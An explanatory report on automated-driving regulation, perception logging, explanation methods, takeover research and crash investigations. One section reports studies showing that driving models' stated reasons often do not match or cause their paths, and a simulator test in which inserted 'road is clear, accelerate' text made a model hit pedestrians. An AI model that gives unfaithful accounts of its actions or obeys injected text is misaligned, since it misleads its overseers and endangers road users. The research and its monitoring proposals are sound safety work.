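| Distraction warning (EU rules) | On | The warning returns at the next start |
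| Driver assistance (Regulation 171) | Off | At any time |
| Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) | Off | At any time |

Drivers must deliberately activate functions that take over sustained driving each time they use them, which is a form of consent, while protective functions turn back on automatically. A 2023 text from the Council of the EU applies this to distraction warnings, which return to normal operation each time someone switches the vehicle on. Tesla's speed margin also resets, so a driver who wants to exceed the limit has to choose that again on every trip.

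Because consent means little if the driver misunderstands the system, Regulation 171 requires free, non-technical information about what the system can do, its limits and how to override it. UNECE accepts that neither the Regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand this material. It also warns that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less. The car therefore has to monitor the driver as well.

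Measures against over-trust can restrict the driver. Inattentive drivers can be locked out of driver assistance even if they want to use it, and a gaze camera monitors them for the whole journey. These restrictions are easy to defend because other road users bear part of the risk and a driver who is locked out of the assistance can still drive without it. The argument would be weaker for a function whose failure could harm only the user.

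Because a passenger in a driverless taxi makes no driving decisions, the passenger's autonomy depends more on knowing what the vehicle is doing and being able to end the trip safely. The designers of the vehicle and the service are responsible for making both possible.

### AI in the rules themselves

These regulations apply whether or not a function uses a trained model, so a driver must be able to override the steering in either case. The regulations give authorities less help in assessing trained components, for example in judging whether the training data covered enough kinds of pedestrian.

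In March 2025 the World Forum set up an informal working group on AI, after a proposal by the United Kingdom and Germany. The group has compiled literature, definitions, a list of uses of AI in regulated safety systems, and draft guiding questions. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* records that the group asked for more time and that a reference document is now due by June 2027.

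The document will not be a regulation. When the Forum created the group, the EU's representative insisted that its work should not prejudge whether countries need binding requirements. A year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group*, Sweden's representative wanted clarity in the longer term on how approval authorities and their technical services should assess the use of AI. The lack of an assessment method may be the more important gap, since without one, two authorities may ask a supplier for quite different evidence about the same detector.

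### China and the United States

China takes part in the UN work but writes its own rules. In January 2026 it was developing a national driver-assistance standard that corresponds to Regulation 171. Its representative also described national rules for automated driving that are based on the draft Global Technical Regulation but add further and more detailed provisions. A supplier therefore can't assume that evidence prepared for a European approval will be sufficient in China.

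European authorities examine a system before drivers use it, but the United States requires no approval before sale. According to RDW, manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and the federal authority, NHTSA, checks them in use. NHTSA can order recalls and requires manufacturers to report crashes involving assisted and automated driving, so it learns more from what happens after sale. ETSC considers Europe worse off in this respect, because no central EU agency collects data on such crashes and investigates them.

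US federal policy on automated driving also relies on voluntary guidance, which NHTSA began updating in July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety management systems among the possible chapters, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but American manufacturers have no federal duty under it to submit a safety case for a driverless car until the country completes its own rulemaking.

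## Tracing and explaining the output of a perception component

Approval before sale and investigation after a crash both depend on someone finding out why a car braked, or why it didn't. For a pedestrian detector, at least four groups need an answer:

- An engineer needs the cause of an error in a form that suggests a fix, for example that the training data contained too few people in reflective jackets.
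- An accident investigator needs the sequence of events, with times, and needs to know which part failed first.
- An approval authority needs grounds for confidence about situations the car has not met yet, so an account of one event is of limited use.
- A driver needs a reason to act, such as a message that a dirty camera has made emergency braking unavailable.

One method rarely serves all four. An image highlighting the pixels that raised the detector's score may help the engineer, but a driver could not use it. The investigator may not need an explanation of the network if the records show that the brakes failed.

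### A log for one braking decision

The table below extends the logging that Borg and colleagues plan for SMIRK. It records the monitor's result separately from the detector's output, because otherwise engineers might retrain a detector that had worked. The entries are invented and describe a single phantom stop.

| Record | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamp | 14:07:31.00, from a clock that all units share | The order of events |
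| Radar | Object 55 m ahead, closing at 50 km/h | Why the detector ran |
| Camera | The image exactly as the network received it | What was in front of the car |
| Versions | Detector 4.2, monitor 1.3, braking software 2.0 | Which model and training data were in use |
| Detector output | Pedestrian, confidence 0.71, position in the image | What the network contributed |
| Monitor verdict | Anomaly score 0.0031, limit 0.004, accepted | Whether the monitor objected |
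| Actuation | Full braking requested at 31.03, brakes acting at 31.10 | Whether the brakes obeyed |
| Driver input | Accelerator fully pressed at 32.60 | Who ended the braking |

Suppose the driver complains that the car braked for no reason on a bend. The stored image shows a bus-stop advertisement with a life-size photograph of a woman. As the car rounded the bend, the advertisement was briefly straight ahead, and the radar detected its metal frame. The time to collision was just under four seconds, so the software ran the detector, which reported a pedestrian. The monitor accepted the image and the car braked. The driver cancelled the braking 1.5 seconds later, when the car had slowed from 50 to about 7 km/h.

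The engineer can now rule out a brake fault, a late signal and an outdated model. Running the stored image through version 4.2 should give 0.71 again. If it doesn't, the problem may be in the hardware or in how the car prepared the image. The engineer can also check whether version 4.3 makes the same mistake.

Several questions remain open:

- Nothing in the log marks the stop as an error. Until a person looks at the image, the entry resembles that of a correct stop.
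- The score of 0.71 doesn't reveal whether the network responded to the woman's face, her outline or the frame around her.
- One event gives no rate. The next hundred posters might cause no braking, or fifty might.
- The version number leads to the training set but not to the images in it that mattered. Borg and colleagues expect engineers to be able to find these too, which version records alone can't provide.

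A missed pedestrian is harder to investigate. The miss appears in the log only if the log records every run of the detector, including those that ended in "no pedestrian". If the radar did not detect the person, the detector did not run and there is no entry.

Small design choices determine whether a log is usable. If the clocks of the camera and the brakes differ by a tenth of a second, the investigator misplaces a car travelling at 50 km/h by 1.4 metres. Borg and colleagues propose automatic face anonymisation to protect privacy, but blurring a face before storage changes the image, so rerunning the component on it may produce a different score. A supplier could store the encrypted original for a limited time and blur only the copies it keeps for training.

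### The recorders that the law requires

New cars in the EU must have an event data recorder, which records the car's motion around the time of a crash. UN Regulation 160 sets the technical rules. UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a second device, the data storage system for automated driving, which mainly records whether the driver or the system was driving.

| | Component log | Event data recorder | Data storage system for automated driving |
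|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a record | Each run of the detector | A crash, for instance a speed change of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 s | Activation, takeover request, override, emergency manoeuvre and similar events |
| Main contents | Image, score, versions, monitor verdict | Speed, braking, accelerator and similar data from about 5 s before the crash | Type of event, reason, date and time, software version |
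| Phantom stop by emergency braking, no crash | Full record | Nothing | Nothing |

Hard braking at 8 m/s² changes a car's speed by only about 4 km/h in 0.15 seconds, so the phantom stop at the bus stop would not trigger the event data recorder. A collision with a pedestrian may not change the speed enough either, because a person weighs much less than a car. Regulation 160 partly covers this case by also requiring a record when a pedestrian protection device, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

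Neither legal recorder keeps camera images or confidence scores. Their data could show an investigator that the car braked from 50 km/h while the driver's foot was on the accelerator, but not that the detector had mistaken a poster for a woman. The rules are still developing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* lists a proposal on data storage among the amendments to draft Regulation 185 on automated driving. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but like Articles 13 and 14 it doesn't apply directly to cars. For now, a manufacturer that wants the component log has to ask for it in its agreement with the supplier.

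### Methods for explaining a detection

Explanation methods try to identify what led the network to its score, which the log does not record. In the formulas below, x is the camera image, xᵢ is one pixel value in it, and F(x) is the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present at a given place.

**Gradient saliency** measures how strongly the score would react to a tiny change in each pixel:

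Sᵢ = |∂F(x)/∂xᵢ|

The result is a heat map over the image. For the poster, it might highlight the woman's outline. This shows only that the score is sensitive to those pixels at this exact image, not how much they contributed to it. Suppose a score increases with some visual evidence until the evidence reaches 1, then stays at its maximum. If the evidence is 2, a small change in it doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero even though the whole score comes from that evidence.

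**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by starting from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score. The values for all pixels always add up to F(x) − F(x′). If a black image scores 0.01 and the poster scores 0.71, the method distributes 0.70 among the pixels.

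The attribution depends on the baseline image. A pixel that is black in both the input and the baseline gets a value of zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, a pedestrian's black coat therefore seems to contribute nothing, which is a serious flaw in an explanation of a detector that has to work at night.

**Perturbation methods** hide parts of the image and watch the score. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, uses one called D-RISE, which suits detectors because it tracks both the label and the position. For each altered image, it takes the response

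f(x) = max [IoU(b, b₀) × s]

over all the pedestrians that the detector reports. Here s is the confidence, b the new box, b₀ the original box, and IoU the share of their combined area that the two boxes have in common. D-RISE applies N random masks Mᵢ to a crop R around the person and averages them, weighted by the response:

S = (1/Np) × Σ f(R ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ

where p is the probability that a mask leaves a given cell visible. Areas that tend to be visible when the response is high get a high value. For the poster, the map could show that the detection weakens when a mask covers the legs but not when it covers the frame. This is closer to an experiment than a gradient is, since the method actually changes the input. However, an image with black patches is unlike anything in traffic, and the detector may react to the patches themselves.

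Florez-Zela used 2,000 masks per explanation. SMIRK typically takes 22 milliseconds to process an image, so processing 2,000 masked images would take about 44 seconds. D-RISE is therefore suitable for use in the laboratory but too slow for use in the car.

**Concept-based explanations** describe a network's output using concepts that people can name. Kim and colleagues published one such method in 2018. An engineer collects images with a concept, such as reflective jackets, and images without it, then finds the direction v in the network's internal activations h(x) that separates the two sets. The sign of ∇F(h(x)) · v shows whether moving in that direction raises or lowers the pedestrian score F. If it is negative for 80% of pedestrian images, the network probably treats reflective jackets as evidence against a pedestrian. The method can test only concepts that somebody thought of, and the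 direction found for reflective jackets may also capture the roadworks that usually surround them.

**Example-based explanations** point to training images instead of pixels. The simplest version retrieves the images whose internal activations most resemble those of the poster. If they are all frontal portraits of standing women, the engineer has a plausible lead, although similarity doesn't prove that these images caused the error. Influence functions estimate how the loss L (the network's measure of its own error) on image x would change if training image z counted for slightly more:

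I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to every pair of parameters. For a detector with 7.5 million parameters, that is about 56 trillion numbers, so engineers have to approximate H. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in 2020 that such estimates are often fragile for deep networks.

Engineers who work with a simulator have a more direct option. They can replace the woman on the poster with a man, a dog or a bottle, or remove the frame, and run the detector again. This shows how the detector responds to each variant without requiring any theory about pixels.

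### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network relied on, but nobody can judge this by looking at the explanation. For example, a heat map that outlines a person looks convincing because people recognise pedestrians by their outline, even if the network relied on something else.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and computing the maps again. A faithful map should change completely, because the network has lost everything it learned. Some popular methods produced almost the same map, so they were mostly tracing edges in the image. Plain gradient maps did change. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about which parts of the image mattered.

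*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, summarises later work that raised further doubts. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network, and found that several methods performed close to a random ranking. Others showed that changes to an image too small to see can alter its saliency map. An investigator should therefore not treat a heat map as the same kind of evidence as a time stamp.

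In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues published a proof of a more general limit. It applies to methods, such as integrated gradients, whose values add up to the full score and which treat sums of models consistently. For sufficiently flexible networks, these values can be no better than random guessing for answering certain questions about the network's behaviour. For example, an engineer may be unable to tell from the attributions whether a slightly brighter jacket would raise or lower the score, because two networks can have identical attributions for the same image and respond in opposite ways. Real detectors may be better behaved than the worst case, so the theorem doesn't show that every heat map is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly, much as in the simulator example.

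Florez-Zela's 2026 audit shows that even measuring an explanation's faithfulness is difficult. It used a standard pedestrian detector, YOLOv8s, and 300 detected pedestrians from each of two sets of street recordings, PIE and JAAD. The test deleted the pixels that the explanation ranked as most important first and tracked how fast the detection weakened. An explanation counts as faithful if the area under the resulting curve is small, because this means it found the pixels that mattered.

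This measure depends strongly on how strong a detection was before any deletion, because a curve that starts low has little area under it however faithful the explanation is. The area's correlation with initial detection strength was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. In PIE, the area rose from 0.083 for the least confident third of detections to 0.200 for the most confident third, which made explanations look least faithful for the most confident detections. A supplier that reported the raw figures could claim that its explanations were most reliable for the least confident pedestrian detections, when the low areas mostly reflected how weak those detections were.

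After matching detections by strength, Florez-Zela still found a difference between the two datasets. For detections of medium strength, the area was 0.034 to 0.048 larger in PIE, so the same method explained the same detector less faithfully there. A supplier that validates its explanations in one city therefore can't assume that the result will hold in another. The audit covered one detector and only the pedestrians it found, so it excluded missed pedestrians, the cases an investigator would most want explained.

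### Driving models that state their reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera video and text, such as navigation instructions, and outputs a sentence and a planned path for the car. The sentence might be "The car should move slightly to the right because a stopped truck is blocking the left of the lane." This seems to solve the problem of explanation, since a driver or a judge could read the sentence.

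When NVIDIA launched its Alpamayo 1 model in January 2026, it claimed that the model's reasoning traces show "the logic behind each decision". For the later Alpamayo 2 Super, it advertises decisions that developers can inspect and traces that support safety work aligned with ISO/PAS 8800. According to NVIDIA, a separate network in this later model produces the vehicle's path from the reasoning model's internal representation. The path therefore doesn't have to follow from the written trace. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes other designs in which the text and the path come from the same visual features and neither explicitly depends on the other.

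A smaller version can run in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to produce a path from an image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.5 metres in that time. To save computing time, the model generates reasoning only when needed, so a log would contain no stated reason for much of the driving. The gaps could include moments when the model failed to detect that reasoning was needed.

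#### Is the reason true, and does the car follow it?

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. A third of the stated reasons were unreliable, mostly because they did not match the scene. One referred to a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Among the 100 outputs with reliable reasons, the planned path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre in 26, leaving 74 with both a reliable reason and a path that matched it.

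Reasons for following a lane or another car were much more reliable than reasons for changing lanes, of which 16 out of 42 passed. The sample deliberately covered many kinds of manoeuvre, so the pass rates do not represent ordinary driving. A single person labelled most of the examples.

Even if the sentence matches the path, it may not have caused the model to choose that path. The model could choose a path from the images and produce a matching sentence separately. To test for causation, researchers have to change the sentence and see whether the path changes.

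#### Does the reason cause the action?

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this for four models. They kept the camera images the same and edited the model's own sentence, for instance by reversing the decision or inserting one from another scene. They then subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, because a model may react to any change of wording. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

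Changing the text's meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the camera did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the text was missing or replaced by filler than when its meaning changed. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. But a blank camera is an extreme comparison. The edit with the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 still moved the end of its path about 2 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane.

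They also compared each stated direction with where the unedited path ended. Alpamayo 1.5 moved in the stated direction in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. The comparison probably makes Alpamayo look worse than it is, because many of its manoeuvres are small shifts within a lane, and on a road that bends right, a car that moves slightly left in its lane still ends up further to the right. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the path relative to the lane. AutoVLA's words and actions agree even though changing the meaning of the words has little effect, so agreement alone is not good evidence that the words determine the actions.

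In *VLADriveBench*, Uber researchers Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a stronger link between models' reasoning and their driving. They inserted sentences into the models' reasoning in a driving simulator. On an empty road, text about a car ahead slowed Alpamayo 1.5, which travelled 20 metres less than usual over 5.9 seconds. ORION also reacted to inserted text, but regardless of its meaning. Shuffling the words had the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Yet ORION's stated intentions matched its actions more consistently than Alpamayo's did.

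If a reason really controls the car, a false reason can cause a crash. A model whose stated reasons don't affect its driving avoids this error, but those reasons can't explain its actions. When the researchers repeatedly inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. Without the text, it stopped every time. A stopped car filling the lane was conspicuous enough that the text made no difference. Alpamayo had been trained on real roads and not in the simulator, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

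*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a single-scene test in which swapping in contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's path unchanged. It also found almost no correlation, across 13 models, between answering questions about causes in a scene correctly and predicting the right path. This result is a good reason not to infer driving skill from fluent answers, but it doesn't show what happens inside any one model.

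Most plausibly, Alpamayo 1.5's sentences influence its path, mainly when the images are ambiguous, and the images alone often determine the path. An investigator can therefore treat a logged sentence as a record of what the model output and perhaps as a clue to the cause, but not as the equivalent of a driver's truthful statement. These tests used Alpamayo 1.5 and other models, so the second generation may behave differently.

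Training a model to drive better doesn't necessarily make its stated reasons more faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The path often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a critic that rewards consistency between the scene, the reasoning and the action. By their measure, faithfulness was 4% higher than with the best existing method and 18% higher than with training on path error alone. They accept that a consistent account can still be a rationalisation. One of the researchers, Marco Pavone of Stanford and NVIDIA, also co-wrote NVIDIA's description of Alpamayo 2 Edge, so the doubts about stated reasons come partly from within the company.

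An unfaithful reason can still be useful as a check. Yu and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when the path doesn't match the stated reason. When the reasons were reliable, 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. However, the monitor produced many false alarms, and some unsafe paths matched their reasons perfectly.

Companies can gather better evidence without giving such a model control. According to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*, the Swedish firm Einride will first run Alpamayo alongside its existing software and compare their decisions. Einride plans a live road evaluation for the second half of 2027.

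### Does safety require explanations?

Kuznietsov and colleagues argue in their 2024 review that explainability is essential for safe automated driving. In their view, safety-critical systems can't rely fully on black boxes, because nobody can currently certify these as safe. They find five ways in which explanations can help:

- engineers can build a component that people can understand from the start
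- a simpler model can imitate the black box
- a runtime monitor can show why it raised an alarm
- a component can output an explanation alongside its result
- engineers can use explanations in testing, for instance to find scenarios that cause failures

They don't think explanations are enough by themselves, and they base their case partly on uses after a failure, such as debugging and establishing liability.

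The opposing view is that safety depends on how often a system causes harm, which tests measure directly. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made this argument for medicine in 2021, recommending thorough validation over current explanation methods. In driving, SMIRK's safety case relies on test results, data requirements and a runtime monitor, not on explanations of individual outputs. The evidence the Dutch authority has described for Tesla's driver assistance is also mainly test runs and fleet data. Both systems have a driver as a backup, though, so neither shows that testing would be enough for a car without one.

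Testing also showed that SMIRK's safety cage rejected the construction worker, but did not show why. Adding construction workers to the data might not help if the cause was his posture or the colour of the background. A manufacturer could withhold SMIRK from release without knowing the cause, but an engineer needs to know it to make a lasting repair.

A better argument for explanations is that testing can't cover every condition, so an authority has to judge whether good results will carry over to untested ones. If every pedestrian in the test images stood on a zebra crossing, a detector could score well by recognising the stripes, and a heat map might reveal this when the error rate did not. An engineer who suspected this shortcut could then test for it by photographing people away from crossings and measuring the detector's performance. However, the evidence that explanations are faithful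 to the model is too weak for a heat map that shows no shortcut to count as proof that none exists.

ISO/PAS 8800 is compatible with both positions. Before it was published, Kuznietsov and colleagues complained that no standard dealt explicitly with this kind of AI in automated driving, which is no longer true. Because the document calls for an assurance argument specific to each project, a supplier can use explanations as evidence but has to show which claim they support. NVIDIA's statement that its traces support such work is consistent with this, but it doesn't establish that a trace is sufficient evidence for any particular claim. Aviation guidance is more explicit and separates explanations for engineers from those for pilots.

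For an ordinary pedestrian detector, the case for requiring logs is much stronger than the case for requiring an explanation of each output. After the false stop at the bus stop, the rate of false detections on several thousand images of posters, before and after retraining, would be more useful for the supplier to send the manufacturer than a heat map of the woman on the poster.

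## What experiments and crash investigations show about human supervisors

A log showing that one driver cancelled a phantom stop 1.5 seconds after it began can't establish what share of other drivers would have done the same, and any safety case that relies on a driver depends on that share. Researchers have studied supervising drivers in simulators, on test tracks and in ordinary traffic, and crash investigators have documented cases in which the supervisor did nothing until it was too late.

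### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled the mean times from 129 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the average as 2.72 seconds and the range as 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

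Individual drivers differ even more than the pooled data shows, because each value in that data is the mean for one experimental condition, as *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) explains. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reported individual times ranging from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations. Most drivers are fairly quick but a minority take much longer, so a manufacturer that designs for the average driver will give that minority too little time.

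Some drivers may have been slow to take over because they felt no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to separate the ability to take over from the motivation, and they found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent. Drivers were also faster if they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and if the takeover request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light. Age had no consistent effect.

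Drivers who had been through one takeover in an experiment were faster the next time. This is a reason to be careful with takeover times measured in the laboratory, because participants expect something to happen, while a car owner may get a first takeover request after months of uneventful driving.

Average reaction times can also leave out the worst result, which is no response at all. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) reports that drivers missed 11 takeover requests while entering a destination and 7 during a visual search task. The experiment also compared a head-up display with one lower down. Counting each miss as the maximum of 7 seconds increased the difference in mean reaction time between the displays to 618 milliseconds. A car maker comparing two warning designs should therefore check how many drivers never reacted, as well as how quickly the others did.

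With more warning time, drivers generally take over more slowly but handle the takeover better. However, Liang and colleagues conclude that results get worse when the warning comes unnecessarily early, and according to one study in their review, drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Liang's team proposes that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. This would suit slow drivers better than a fixed time, but it requires another trained model, whose errors would put those same drivers most at risk.

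### After the driver has taken over

A driver who has started to brake may still be getting closer to a collision. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. It analyses 6,206 in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another vehicle, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

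In 2,031 of these cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual driving, so a time budget that ends when the driver touches the pedal is too short.

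Most of these takeovers were not close calls. Across all takeovers with a closing vehicle ahead, the median of the lowest time-to-collision fell from 12.8 to 8.7 seconds, which is still comfortable. The close calls were among 323 rapid approaches that Wang and Zhou found in a separate review of safety-critical cases. In 40% of those, the time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

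In about 30% of the rapid approaches, a vehicle visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late, or did not match it, which hints at component failure. The recordings do not show which sensor or piece of software was responsible.

The sample has two limits. All the cars carried equipment running openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners install themselves, so many of the drivers were probably enthusiasts. The dataset also contains only takeovers, so it omits cases where a driver should have intervened but didn't.

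### Attention under partial automation

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared Level 2 driving with manual driving. People looked away from the road more when the automation was on, a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation. Mental workload did not differ overall.

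The evidence that drivers do more side tasks, such as texting, is weaker. Across eight studies, the effect was large in simulators but not statistically significant on real roads. The road result may be too low, because most of the studies had a researcher watching or restricted phone use. On the other hand, the one study that compared drivers with and without a choice about using the automation found fewer side tasks when they had the choice.

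Drivers seem to supervise automation less well as they gain experience with it. In two of the studies, only drivers who were used to the automation did more side tasks with it than without it. A manufacturer that tests its warnings on new users may therefore overestimate how well its customers will supervise after a year.

Driver monitoring is the usual remedy, but drivers can learn to respond to its warnings without learning to supervise the system. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla with its older Autopilot system for a month. They covered over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. The drivers soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but the longer they used the system, the more they looked away and did other things in the moments around a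 warning.

Even a driver who is watching the road may not act. In test-track experiments that Victor and colleagues reported in 2018, people supervised a very reliable car for about 30 minutes before it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A gaze camera can't detect that expectation, because the driver is looking in the right place.

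Crash statistics don't show that partial automation makes up for these problems. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined crash and insurance records for BMW and Nissan cars. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as emergency braking. The findings don't show that partial automation causes crashes either. Such records usually show which features a car had, but not whether they were on.

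### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

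| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for 1 s and gives no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking ahead |
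| 0.02 s | Automation switches off | Starts to steer |

The operator clearly failed to supervise the car. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimates that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. That was probably enough for someone with a foot above the brake, as Uber's rules required, although 2 seconds leaves little margin.

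Uber's engineers had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second, during which the system could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her when that second began. By the time an alert sounded, nobody could have avoided the collision.

The perception software failed first. Each time it changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators reported encountering them occasionally.

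Some of the causes were management decisions. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely watched the in-car video of operators. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

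Uber delayed the braking because it was worried about false alarms. Borg and colleagues were also worried about phantom braking when they designed SMIRK's safety cage. Both designs reduce unnecessary stops by relying more on a person to catch real emergencies.

### Two crashes in hands-free mode

The same trade-off appears in a commercial product. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Both cars were using Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. They hit stationary vehicles at night at almost 120 km/h, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered beforehand.

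Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control was designed not to slow down for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving, because it might misidentify a bridge or road sign as a stationary vehicle and brake unnecessarily. Ford did not expect the car's emergency braking to recognise a stationary vehicle reliably in such conditions either. The driver was therefore the only dependable protection, but the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

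Ford's driver monitoring system gave its first alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance back restarted the count. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car travels about 167 metres in five seconds. UN Regulation 171 has similar limits, so a system that meets them could also fail to alert a driver who keeps looking away between brief glances at the road, unless the manufacturer's strategy for repeated glances detects this pattern.

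| Crash | Person | Interface | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Looking at a phone | No alert when the car held back braking | Never classified the pedestrian correctly |
| San Antonio | Distracted, probably by the navigation screen | Brief glances reset the distraction timer | No response to a stationary car |
| Philadelphia | Impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone, and speeding | Could not tell a phone held in the line of sight from the road | No response to a stationary car |

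In both Ford crashes, another driver had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier, although one of those drivers then hit the barriers. A person who was driving could evidently see the hazard.

The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. If a supplier halves its detector's error rate, crashes may therefore not fall by exactly half, because the number also depends on how much the drivers relax.

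### The inquiries into Tesla's supervised systems

When NHTSA closed its long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their checks on driver attention, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether that recall had worked.

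Two further inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system that the Dutch authority RDW approved for Europe. One began in October 2024 and covers the system's performance in poor visibility. NHTSA has linked this problem to nine crashes, one of them fatal, and has upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall. According to Bloomberg News, the regulator is concerned that the system does not detect when its cameras' view has deteriorated and so does not warn the driver. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that an update from Tesla might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. The suspected faults are in the component and the interface, though a supervising driver can also notice poor visibility, such as fog, without a warning.

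The other inquiry, from October 2025, covers traffic violations in about 2.88 million cars. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) gives the initial count as 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injured people. Six reports describe cars that ran a red light at a junction and hit another vehicle. A driver can see a red light without help from the interface, so in these cases both the system and the supervision appear to have failed. The counts don't show how long each driver had to react.

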